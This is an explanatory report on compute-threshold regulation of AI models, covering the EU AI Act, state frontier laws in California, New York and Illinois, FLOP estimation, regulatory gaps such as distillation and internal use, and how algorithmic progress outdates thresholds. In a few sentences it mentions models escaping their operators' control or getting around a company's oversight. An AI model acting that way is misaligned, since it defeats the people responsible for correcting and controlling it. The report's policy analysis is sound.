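# Legal and Standards-Based Limits on AI Capabilities and How They Fail

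## What counts as a legal limit on AI capability

A legal limit on AI capability is a government rule that applies to an AI system because of how powerful the system is, or how powerful officials expect it to be. Governments have been writing such rules since 2023, mostly for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Governments worry that a sufficiently capable model could help people make biological weapons or attack computer networks, or could escape its operators' control.

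Most of the legal limits in force are thresholds above which a developer must do some reporting and testing, and they do not stop anyone from building a more capable model. The European Union's AI Act is the clearest example. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists the developer's resulting duties, none of which forbids training a larger model: notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft and attack.

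### Four instruments

The European rule is a *trigger threshold*, a number above which duties begin but which anyone may lawfully cross. Regulators also use such thresholds outside AI. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, puts extra duties on online platforms with 45 million or more monthly users but doesn't prohibit platforms from growing that large.

A *licence* is official permission that a developer must obtain before it can lawfully train, release or export a model. For example, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a US proposal, would have required developers of the models that needed the most computation to submit a safety plan and receive a permit before training or deployment, according to the law-review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

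A *ceiling* is a number or a capability that the law forbids anyone to exceed. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would create a permanent ceiling for "superintelligence" and a temporary one for large models in general. A Hong Kong news report, HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, gives the temporary ceiling as 10²⁵ operations. The number alone shows very little about how strict a law is. The EU uses the same number to trigger a reporting duty, while the American bill would stop the work until a new federal department had a review process running.

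Finally, a *restriction on use or access* governs what people may do with a model, or who may have it, without limiting the model's capability. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, among them social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, takes effect in December 2026. These rules apply regardless of how capable the model is. In June 2026, a US order restricted access by taking two frontier models (those among the most capable of their time) offline.

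A single statute can combine several instruments. The Sanders and Casar bill would also create a licence requirement, because companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*).

### Is there a ceiling in force anywhere?

As of early December 2026, no country or US state appears to have a general ceiling on AI capability in force. The Sanders and Casar bill is still in committee. In Britain, Alex Sobel MP introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September, but Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes it as a private member's bill, meaning it comes from an individual legislator rather than the government.

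The nearest thing to an enacted limit on AI capability is a city ordinance. On 4 November 2026 the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7–0 to prohibit the distribution and deployment of artificial superintelligence within city limits. Mayor Kerry Thomson vetoed the ordinance on 19 November. *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* (Askins, 2026) reported that the council could override the veto on 2 December with six of its nine votes. Even if it did, the ordinance would bind only one city, and Dave Rollo, the councilmember who wrote it, concedes that nobody can currently enforce it. Rollo wants hundreds of cities to pass the same ordinance until higher levels of government have to respond, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026).

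### Why lawmakers count computation

Legislators who worry about what a model can do would presumably prefer a rule that limits its capabilities directly. Such a rule is hard to apply before training, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet and forecasts of its abilities are unreliable. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Early versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, but performance rose well above chance at around 2 × 10²² FLOP of training.

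Some researchers think such leaps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show steady improvement. They may be right, but this is of limited help to a regulator, because the all-or-nothing result is often the one that matters, such as whether a car crashes, and someone would still have to choose the right finer measure before the training run.

Computation is different because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts. *Training compute* is the total number of operations used to train a model, not the number per second. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $7 million, and for 10²⁶ about $70 million, at a price they call rather optimistic. A company about to spend that much will already have calculated how much compute it needs. The company that rents out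 the chips can check the total without seeing the training data or the model's design. The cost also keeps most small firms and university groups below the legal threshold, so they need no special exemption.

Training compute is thus a *proxy*, an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. To decide which models count as general-purpose at all, the European Commission chose one number that developers can estimate rather than a list of tasks or capabilities, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes.

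Training compute is a good proxy for risk only if three correlations hold: more compute lowers the model's "loss" (the amount of error in its predictions), lower loss brings greater capability, and greater capability brings greater risk. The link from compute to loss is the best documented, through regularities that researchers call scaling laws. The link from capability to risk is much looser, since risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can absorb an attack. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

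A computation threshold also misses some dangerous systems. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Such specialised tools can need so little computation that no threshold for general-purpose models would cover them.

Heim and Koessler conclude from this that cruder measures should carry lighter duties. They would use training compute as an initial filter, then test the model itself to decide which safeguards the developer must adopt. This seems right, and it largely explains why legislators have mostly written triggers rather than ceilings. If a trigger catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on reports, whereas a ceiling would prevent anyone from using the model.

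### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate for a language model is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numerical values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, counting repeats.

The 6 is roughly the number of arithmetic operations that training performs per parameter for each token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Training then requires a second pass, backwards through the model, to work out how to adjust each parameter. This pass takes about twice as many operations as the first, or four, which brings the total to six. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), calculates its totals this way. It leaves out the "attention" operation, which relates tokens to one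 another, because attention typically used less than 10% of the total in the models it covers.

Meta published enough about its largest Llama 3 model for anyone to try the formula. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so

C = 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which matches the total that Meta reports. The model is nearly four times over the EU's line of 10²⁵. It is also well short of 10²⁶, the number that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced in 2023 (President Trump has since revoked the order) and that state laws have used since. On the formula, the training run passed the European number after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through. To reach the American one, Meta would have had to continue to about 41 trillion.

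The formula measures the compute used in training, not the size of the model. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists estimates for several small models. One with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, comes to 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. Another, Qwen3-1.7B, has about a fifth as many parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and comes to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The EU also has a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which it presumes that a model is general-purpose. The smaller model is above this threshold and the larger one is below it.

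Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and *UberWeb* follows the usual practice of counting only the active ones when estimating training compute. If a developer built a model with as many parameters as the big Llama and trained it on the same amount of text, but with only one parameter in ten active at a time, the estimate would fall to 3.8 × 10²⁴, below the EU's 10²⁵ line.

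Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware. The law firm WilmerHale reports in *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) that developers may use either method in the EU, provided they record how they did it. Heim and Koessler work an example with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ a week. At that rate, the big Llama would have needed 200,000 chip-weeks, equivalent to 10,000 chips running for twenty weeks. Real chips run well below their rated speed, so the true figure on A100s would be higher, but someone with only the rental records could still tell whether a run of this size exceeded 10²⁵ operations.

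There is less agreement on which computation counts toward the total. The AI Act's preamble includes fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. They argued in 2024 that fine-tuning usually adds about 1%, and that developers repeat it so often that re-measuring each time would be unworkable. They also think the exact counting method is not critical while training compute grows about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a model far from the threshold, but counting the attention operation, which the formula leaves out, could push a model estimated at 9.5 × 10²⁴ over it.

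No version of the count includes *inference compute*, the computation a trained model uses each time someone runs it, although developers can raise performance by using more inference compute.

### The chain behind a limit

A number in a statute does nothing by itself. For any limit to work, people have to complete six steps:

1. define what the limit covers;
2. measure models against the definition;
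3. detect the models that their developers have not reported;
4. decide that a particular model is over the line;
5. sanction a developer who ignores the decision;
6. revise the rule as the technology changes.

The EU's trigger covers most of these. The definition is 10²⁵ FLOP, and the measurement is the estimate just described. Detection depends heavily on the developer, who must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold. The Commission can also treat a model as carrying systemic risk on other technical criteria, and it can raise or lower the threshold by a "delegated act", without a new law.

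The Bloomington ordinance lacked such answers. It defines superintelligence as technology "vastly outperforming any human" in measures of intelligence and able to improve itself autonomously. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compared this to an ordinance against drugs that are "too strong" and asked how anyone would know. Without an agreed definition, the city could not measure whether a system exceeded the limit. Detection was also a problem. Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026) quotes the mayor's concern that the city might have to monitor private digital activity, and Thomson also questioned what authority the city had to decide such cases. The sanctions were weak too, and Rollo himself said that fining OpenAI $2,500 a day would not matter. To block revision, an early draft required 95% of eligible voters to agree before the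 city could repeal the ban, but the council removed that requirement. Bloomington is easy to criticize because it is a small city with no technical staff, but a national ceiling on superintelligence would need the same six steps, and more money would not supply the missing definition.

### Three families of failure

*Evasion* means that a developer keeps the capability but stays outside the rule, for instance by splitting up or under-reporting a training run, or by moving it to another country. This undermines measurement and detection. Heim and Koessler consider training compute fairly resistant to evasion, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a worse model.

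*Under-enforcement* means that a developer breaks the rule and the authorities do nothing effective about it. They may lack staff or legal powers, or they may no longer want the rule. This can happen even when the definition is perfect.

*Obsolescence* can occur even if everyone acts in good faith. The threshold stays fixed while the technology advances, so it no longer identifies the models that lawmakers had in mind. It can end up covering too many models or too few. Only two models had used more than 10²³ FLOP of training compute in 2017, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts over 200, so a threshold set there to single out exceptional models would now cover ordinary ones too. Meanwhile, *algorithmic efficiency*, the capability gained from a given amount of training compute, keeps rising, so models can stay under a fixed threshold and still do what once required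 crossing it.

It can be hard to tell whether a developer is evading a limit or the limit has become obsolete. In *distillation*, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one and gets similar abilities cheaply. A company might do this to stay under a threshold, or only because small models cost less to run. The training records would look the same in both cases, so a regulator who wanted to punish only evasion would have to prove intent.

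## Training-compute thresholds in current law

Four laws impose duties on developers of AI models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute: the EU's AI Act at 10²⁵ FLOP, and state laws in California, New York and Illinois at 10²⁶. Developers may lawfully cross these thresholds. The EU and California rules already apply, and the other two laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The scope of each law also depends heavily on details such as which computation a developer has to count and which companies are exempt.

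### The European rule, step by step

The Act's systemic-risk rules cover only general-purpose models, so a developer must first determine whether its model is one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) pair the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP with a second condition, that the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that meets both conditions but can do only a narrow job is exempt. The examples of models outside the rules include ones for speech transcription, chess and weather modelling, even when trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

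Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities unless someone shows otherwise.

A "provider" must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider is roughly the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers will often learn this before training starts, because they reserve chips for large runs in advance and can estimate the total compute. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to keep monitoring, since later training could push the model over. In the notice, the provider gives the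 compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and explains how it made the estimate.

In the same notice, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission expects evidence such as benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as an argument, because it considers that a model with safeguards still carries the risk they are meant to manage. Filing an objection doesn't suspend the provider's duties, which apply from the moment the model meets the condition until the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the argument.

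Because the Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, this argument gets easier to make as those models improve. Suppose the leading models use 10²⁷ FLOP and a company trains one with 2 × 10²⁵. Its model exceeds the threshold but is probably nowhere near the most advanced, and the Commission has said it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. Rebuttals could therefore have some of the same effect as raising the threshold, one model at a time. Each company would still have to notify the Commission, assemble its evidence and comply while it waits for a decision.

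The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold as carrying systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, judged by criteria in an annex to the Act. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider, who may ask for a reassessment after six months. If a provider passed the threshold and failed to notify the Commission, the duties apply from the earlier date when the model met the condition.

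Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to keep it in line with the state of the art. The July 2026 version still sets it at 10²⁵. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had been pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But as of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to an update (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments that postponed other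 parts of the Act in 2026, did not change the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review.

It is not clear whether the threshold should rise or fall. Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to amend it, and Heim and Koessler point out that these improvements favour a lower threshold, since developers need less compute to reach a given capability. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it. Regulators may learn that models just above the threshold pose little risk, and cheaper computing brings the rules to smaller firms, which find the duties harder to bear.

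Much of this disagreement is about the threshold's purpose. A regulator who wants to cover every model capable of a certain harm should lower the threshold as methods improve, while one who wants to monitor only the leading models should raise it. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, which supports the French and German position.

### Which computation counts

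The European Commission's guidelines expand the list in the Act's preamble into a general rule that a provider should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

| Counts toward 10²⁵ | Need not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Evaluations, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer then discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
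| Training other models whose weights (learned numerical values) go into the new one | Training the larger model used in distillation |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computation for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. Computation for an experiment that only teaches the researchers a better method doesn't count, even if the method makes the next model much more capable. Excluding it is probably the only workable choice, since nobody could convert the value of a better method into a number of operations.

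Providers may use any estimation method that they judge accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴, below the 10²⁵ threshold, could have a true total of 1.04 × 10²⁵ and still have estimated properly. For the lower threshold of 10²³, providers count only computation that directly updates the model's parameters.

Heim and Koessler leave fine-tuning out partly because the scaling laws behind compute thresholds describe only the main training run. In the cases they knew of in 2024, excluding one small robotics model, fine-tuning used at most about 14% as much compute as the main run. Yet they also cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. If so, counting the operations hardly helps, because a developer who adds 1% to the total and gets the benefit of a fivefold increase has a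 much more capable model but reports almost the same number. The Commission's wider count will change which models exceed the threshold only where later training makes up a large part of the total.

The state laws have a shorter rule, which counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Their definitions don't mention synthetic data or a margin of error. They cover "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU's presumption refers only to floating-point ones. Almost all training uses floating-point arithmetic today, but if that changed, the EU would need to add integer operations to its wording.

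### When modifying a model makes someone a provider

In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a company that adapts another company's model as a new provider only if it changes the model significantly. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A company that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model in this way has to document only its own changes. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modified version does too, and the company that modified it takes on the full duties, including notification.

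The test is a fraction of the original model's training compute because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Meta's largest Llama 3 model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a third of that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. A company could therefore use more compute than that threshold on the modification alone and still not count as a provider. For an original model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, the figure rises to 3.3 × 10²⁶.

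If a modifier doesn't know the original model's total training compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, for models with systemic risk. For the model at 10²⁷, this is a hundred times lower than the threshold for a modifier who knows the total. The Commission concedes that few modifications would currently meet the one-third criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a smaller modification as significant.

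### The three state laws

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and the other two states copied most of its definitions. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text, which defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

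A frontier developer that meets only the 10²⁶ test has fairly light duties. When it releases a model, it must publish a short report with facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report serious safety incidents, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

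Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model. But according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed two versions of New York's RAISE Act. The first became law on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The first version covered models that had used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also defined large developers by their spending on compute, but the amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison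 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The final text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definitions of frontier model and large frontier developer almost word for word. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also exempts Empire AI, a research consortium, and accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers only the company's identity, owners and contacts, and no official has to approve the model, as one would under a licensing system.

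Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The engrossed version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, predates the signing. It has the same two tests and a similar disclosure statement. Its main addition is a requirement that an independent third party audit each large frontier developer every year, beginning in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because the leading developers will operate in all of them.

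| Law | Compute test | Company-size test | Timing | Changing the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵, a rebuttable presumption | None | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Commission, by delegated act |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | In force | Legislature, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology |
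| New York RAISE | Over 10²⁶ | Same | From January 2027 | Legislature; the regulator may recommend updates from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | Same | From January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Legislature; the agency may recommend updates from 2029 |

The big Llama 3 model falls between the two thresholds, so the EU presumes that it carries systemic risk, but it isn't a frontier model under the three states' laws. The state laws also have no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

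California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. The statute directs it to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Both criteria favour a compute threshold over a capability test, at least while capabilities can be tested only on a finished model.

### The filter argument and the dispute over 10²⁵

Heim and Koessler propose using a training-compute threshold as a first filter. It should let regulators see which potentially risky models are coming and make companies spend enough on understanding those risks. It can also trigger precautionary safeguards, as long as regulators can lift them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

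A filter has to be inexpensive and usable early, which rules out capability tests. It also rules out the number of users, which is a good indication of a model's reach but is unknown before release. Heim and Koessler suggest adding both measures later in the process, so that regulators also catch the most widely used models.

It is hard to establish how many models exceed each threshold. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of about 200 models known to exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ and another 126 that may. For 10²⁵, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) relays a count of more than 30, although a month earlier the same publisher had put the number of "notable" models above that threshold at 12. The two figures may cover different sets of models, and both are second-hand, so they support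 an estimate no more precise than "a few dozen". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ when the Illinois law passed, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

The complaint that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP now covers too many models has spread to the US federal debate. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a proposed federal safety threshold at that level, presumably the one in a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic has been circulating. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he objected that leading models use roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, so the threshold is about 100 times below the frontier and would cover developers of much weaker systems. He argued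 that large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small companies and independent developers, and would gain an advantage over them.

The arithmetic is right, and a fixed cost is a heavier burden for a small company, but the firms at risk are not tiny. A well-funded start-up can afford a training run costing around $7 million, but most hobbyists can't, though the cost falls as chips improve.

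A compute threshold used as a first filter should catch some harmless models, because a regulator can clear those after a closer look but may never examine a dangerous model that the filter missed. Distance from the frontier is also a poor measure of danger, because a model that could help someone build a weapon is still dangerous after a competitor trains a larger one.

This reply works only if the duties at the threshold are light. A notification costs a company very little, but a full risk assessment with outside auditors could be a serious expense for a firm of twenty people. The EU rule is more than a filter, because it imposes evaluation, risk reduction and security duties as soon as a model reaches the threshold and leaves the provider to argue that they shouldn't apply. The state laws come closer to what Heim and Koessler recommend for small companies, because the revenue test exempts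 those companies from the expensive duties. A federal threshold of 10²⁵ with the same revenue test would answer most of Sacks's objection, but the objection would be valid if the full duties applied to every developer above the threshold.

### Gaps in the wording and their repairs

Distilled models are the clearest gap. Under the EU guidelines, the developer of a distilled model doesn't have to count the computation used to train the larger one. This exclusion is understandable because the developer may not know that total, but it means a model that is unusually capable for its size can have a low count. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes a clause in the earlier version that addressed this gap by extending the law to smaller models with similar or equivalent capabilities if their compute cost more than $5 million. The final statute has no such clause, and neither do the California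 and Illinois definitions.

In Europe the Commission could designate a distilled model, but the test is again equivalence to the most advanced models, a standard that rises every year. A dangerous distilled model that was a generation behind would be hard to designate on its capabilities alone. The Commission would have to rely on the model's impact, which might not be visible until many people were using it.

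The four laws partly cover *later modification*. When the original developer keeps training a model, all four add the new computation to the old. But California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to meet the 10²⁶ test. A company that fine-tunes another firm's frontier model with a small fraction of that amount doesn't appear to qualify, even though the model still counts as a frontier model.

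Hochul's signing terms implied that the original developer would report incidents caused by an altered model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Under those terms, the developer could explain the limits of its knowledge if an unaffiliated third party had modified the model. The reporting section of the final statute lacks that provision. It requires developers to report incidents "pertaining to" their frontier models, which may or may not include versions altered by third parties.

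The EU's one-third rule is a more explicit fix, but its premise is doubtful. The guidelines justify it by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk, which implies that the provider can foresee the effect of smaller ones. Heim and Koessler cite estimates suggesting that improvements that take little compute can be worth a fivefold increase in training compute. If so, a modification far below the one-third threshold could change a model's risk considerably.

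A company might also divide its business so that the part that trains models has little revenue. The state laws prevent this by adding up the revenues of *affiliates*, meaning businesses that control one another or share a controller. New York and Illinois also define a "person" to include a group acting in concert, which should cover several firms that train one model together. California's act doesn't define the word. An investor without control is not an affiliate, so a start-up with a rich minority shareholder counts only its own revenue.

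New York's final text is weaker than its first on *developers with low revenue*. A start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model before it sells anything. The earlier test, based on spending, would have treated it as a large developer once it had spent $100 million on compute. The final test, based on revenue, does not, and because it uses the previous calendar year's figure, it is also slow to cover a company that grows quickly. The start-up must still publish the short report and disclose incidents, but New York's penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so the state could not use it to fine the start-up if it did neither. The EU has no revenue test, so it does not have this gap. California's Department of Technology could propose a fix, because its yearly review is supposed to keep the definition of a large developer matched to "well-resourced" companies,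 and revenue is only one measure of resources.

*Models used only internally* fall outside rules that apply when a model is released. In all three states, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a company that keeps its best model for its own staff doesn't have to publish a transparency report on it. To address this gap, large frontier developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Their frameworks must also address the possibility that a model gets around the company's oversight. California lets the developer choose a different reasonable schedule for the summaries, whereas New York and Illinois require the regulator's agreement. Smaller frontier developers don't have to send these summaries.

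In the EU, the duties depend on placing a model on the market. The guidelines interpret this to include internal use that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the Union. A model that a company uses only for its own research seems to be exempt, because the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The exclusion is awkward if the main worry is a model escaping its operators' control, since that could happen before anyone sells access to it.

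*Training abroad* is the gap that legislators have closed most thoroughly. The EU applies its rules to any provider that places a model on its market, wherever it is based, and non-European providers must appoint a representative in the Union. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. Crowell & Moring read all three state laws as reaching any developer whose models users in those states can access, which in practice means every major developer in the world.

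If a foreign developer clearly prohibits the distribution and use of its model in the EU, but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the guidelines treat that company as the provider. The rules then apply to a company that may know very little about how the model was trained.

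## How technical progress outdates a compute threshold

The compute thresholds in European and American law are fixed numbers, but technical progress changes which models exceed them. Better methods let developers build dangerous models with less compute than the threshold, and growing training budgets push ordinary models above it. Since these thresholds only trigger duties, an outdated number mostly means that regulators receive information about the wrong models. An outdated ceiling on compute would be worse, because a developer could lawfully build a model that legislators had meant to forbid.

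### How quickly a capability gets cheaper

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. A capability that needs T operations now will then need

T / gᵗ

operations after t years. Take a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the three state laws. If g is 3, a developer can reach it with 10²⁶ / 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, after four years. If g is 60, about 1.7 × 10²⁴ is enough after a single year. Either figure is well below the EU's threshold too. The fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ takes just over two years at the slower rate and less than seven months at the faster one.

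The cost of a given capability falls even faster than the compute it requires, because chips also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year and that efficiency triples, so the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of about 3.9 each year. Heim and Koessler price 10²⁶ operations at $70 million. A capability that required a training run of that size in 2024 would cost about $300,000 to train in 2028. Many university groups could afford that, and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would exempt them all.

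The formula assumes that g stays constant, which can't be right for high values of g. If progress were sixtyfold every year, 10²⁶ operations would fall to about 8 × 10¹⁸ after four years, which a single A100 chip could perform in seven hours. A rate like 60 might describe a short period of catching up, but hardly a steady trend.

### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

The figure of 3 comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They began with a scaling law that predicts a model's loss L from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

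L = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

E is the error that no amount of training removes, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and data, in amounts that grow exponentially with the calendar year. They estimated the growth rates from existing models. Their data ran from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text.

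The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score level, Scher picked the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, plotted their compute against their release dates, and measured how steeply the line fell. The median decline across score levels is 16-fold a year, and an average with weights that Scher chose by judgement is about 60-fold.

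The individual lines range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. The steepest is for a score level that xAI's Grok-3 reached first, with a very large training run, about a week before Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with much less compute. That slope reflects the timing of the two releases rather than an order of magnitude of progress in a week. One commenter objected that the whole result depended on Grok-3 and Meta's largest Llama, which both used a lot of compute for their capabilities. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the average fell from about 60-fold to 44-fold a year but the median stayed at 16-fold, so the median looks like the safer number.

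| Estimate | Factor per year | Reported range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, pre-training only | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct method | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, median line | 16 | 2 to 30,000 |
| Scher, weighted average | 60 | 2 to 30,000 |

The ranges for Scher and the direct method show the spread between individual cases, while the others are statistical intervals. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) used a direct method much like Scher's and called it quite unreliable because they had few data points. Scher replies that Ho and colleagues' main method has the same problem. It relies on just 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families, to establish how capability rises with compute.

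Much of the gap between 3 and 16 comes from what each study counts. Scher includes gains from distillation and from training after the main run. Scher also measures *catch-up*, meaning how soon someone can repeat an existing capability with less compute. Followers have an advantage over leaders, since they know the goal is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. Catch-up matters more for a threshold law because it determines how soon a capability that used to require a report becomes available without one. Scher's method probably overstates the speed of catch-up somewhat, because later models have had more training aimed at benchmarks and many use more computation when they run.

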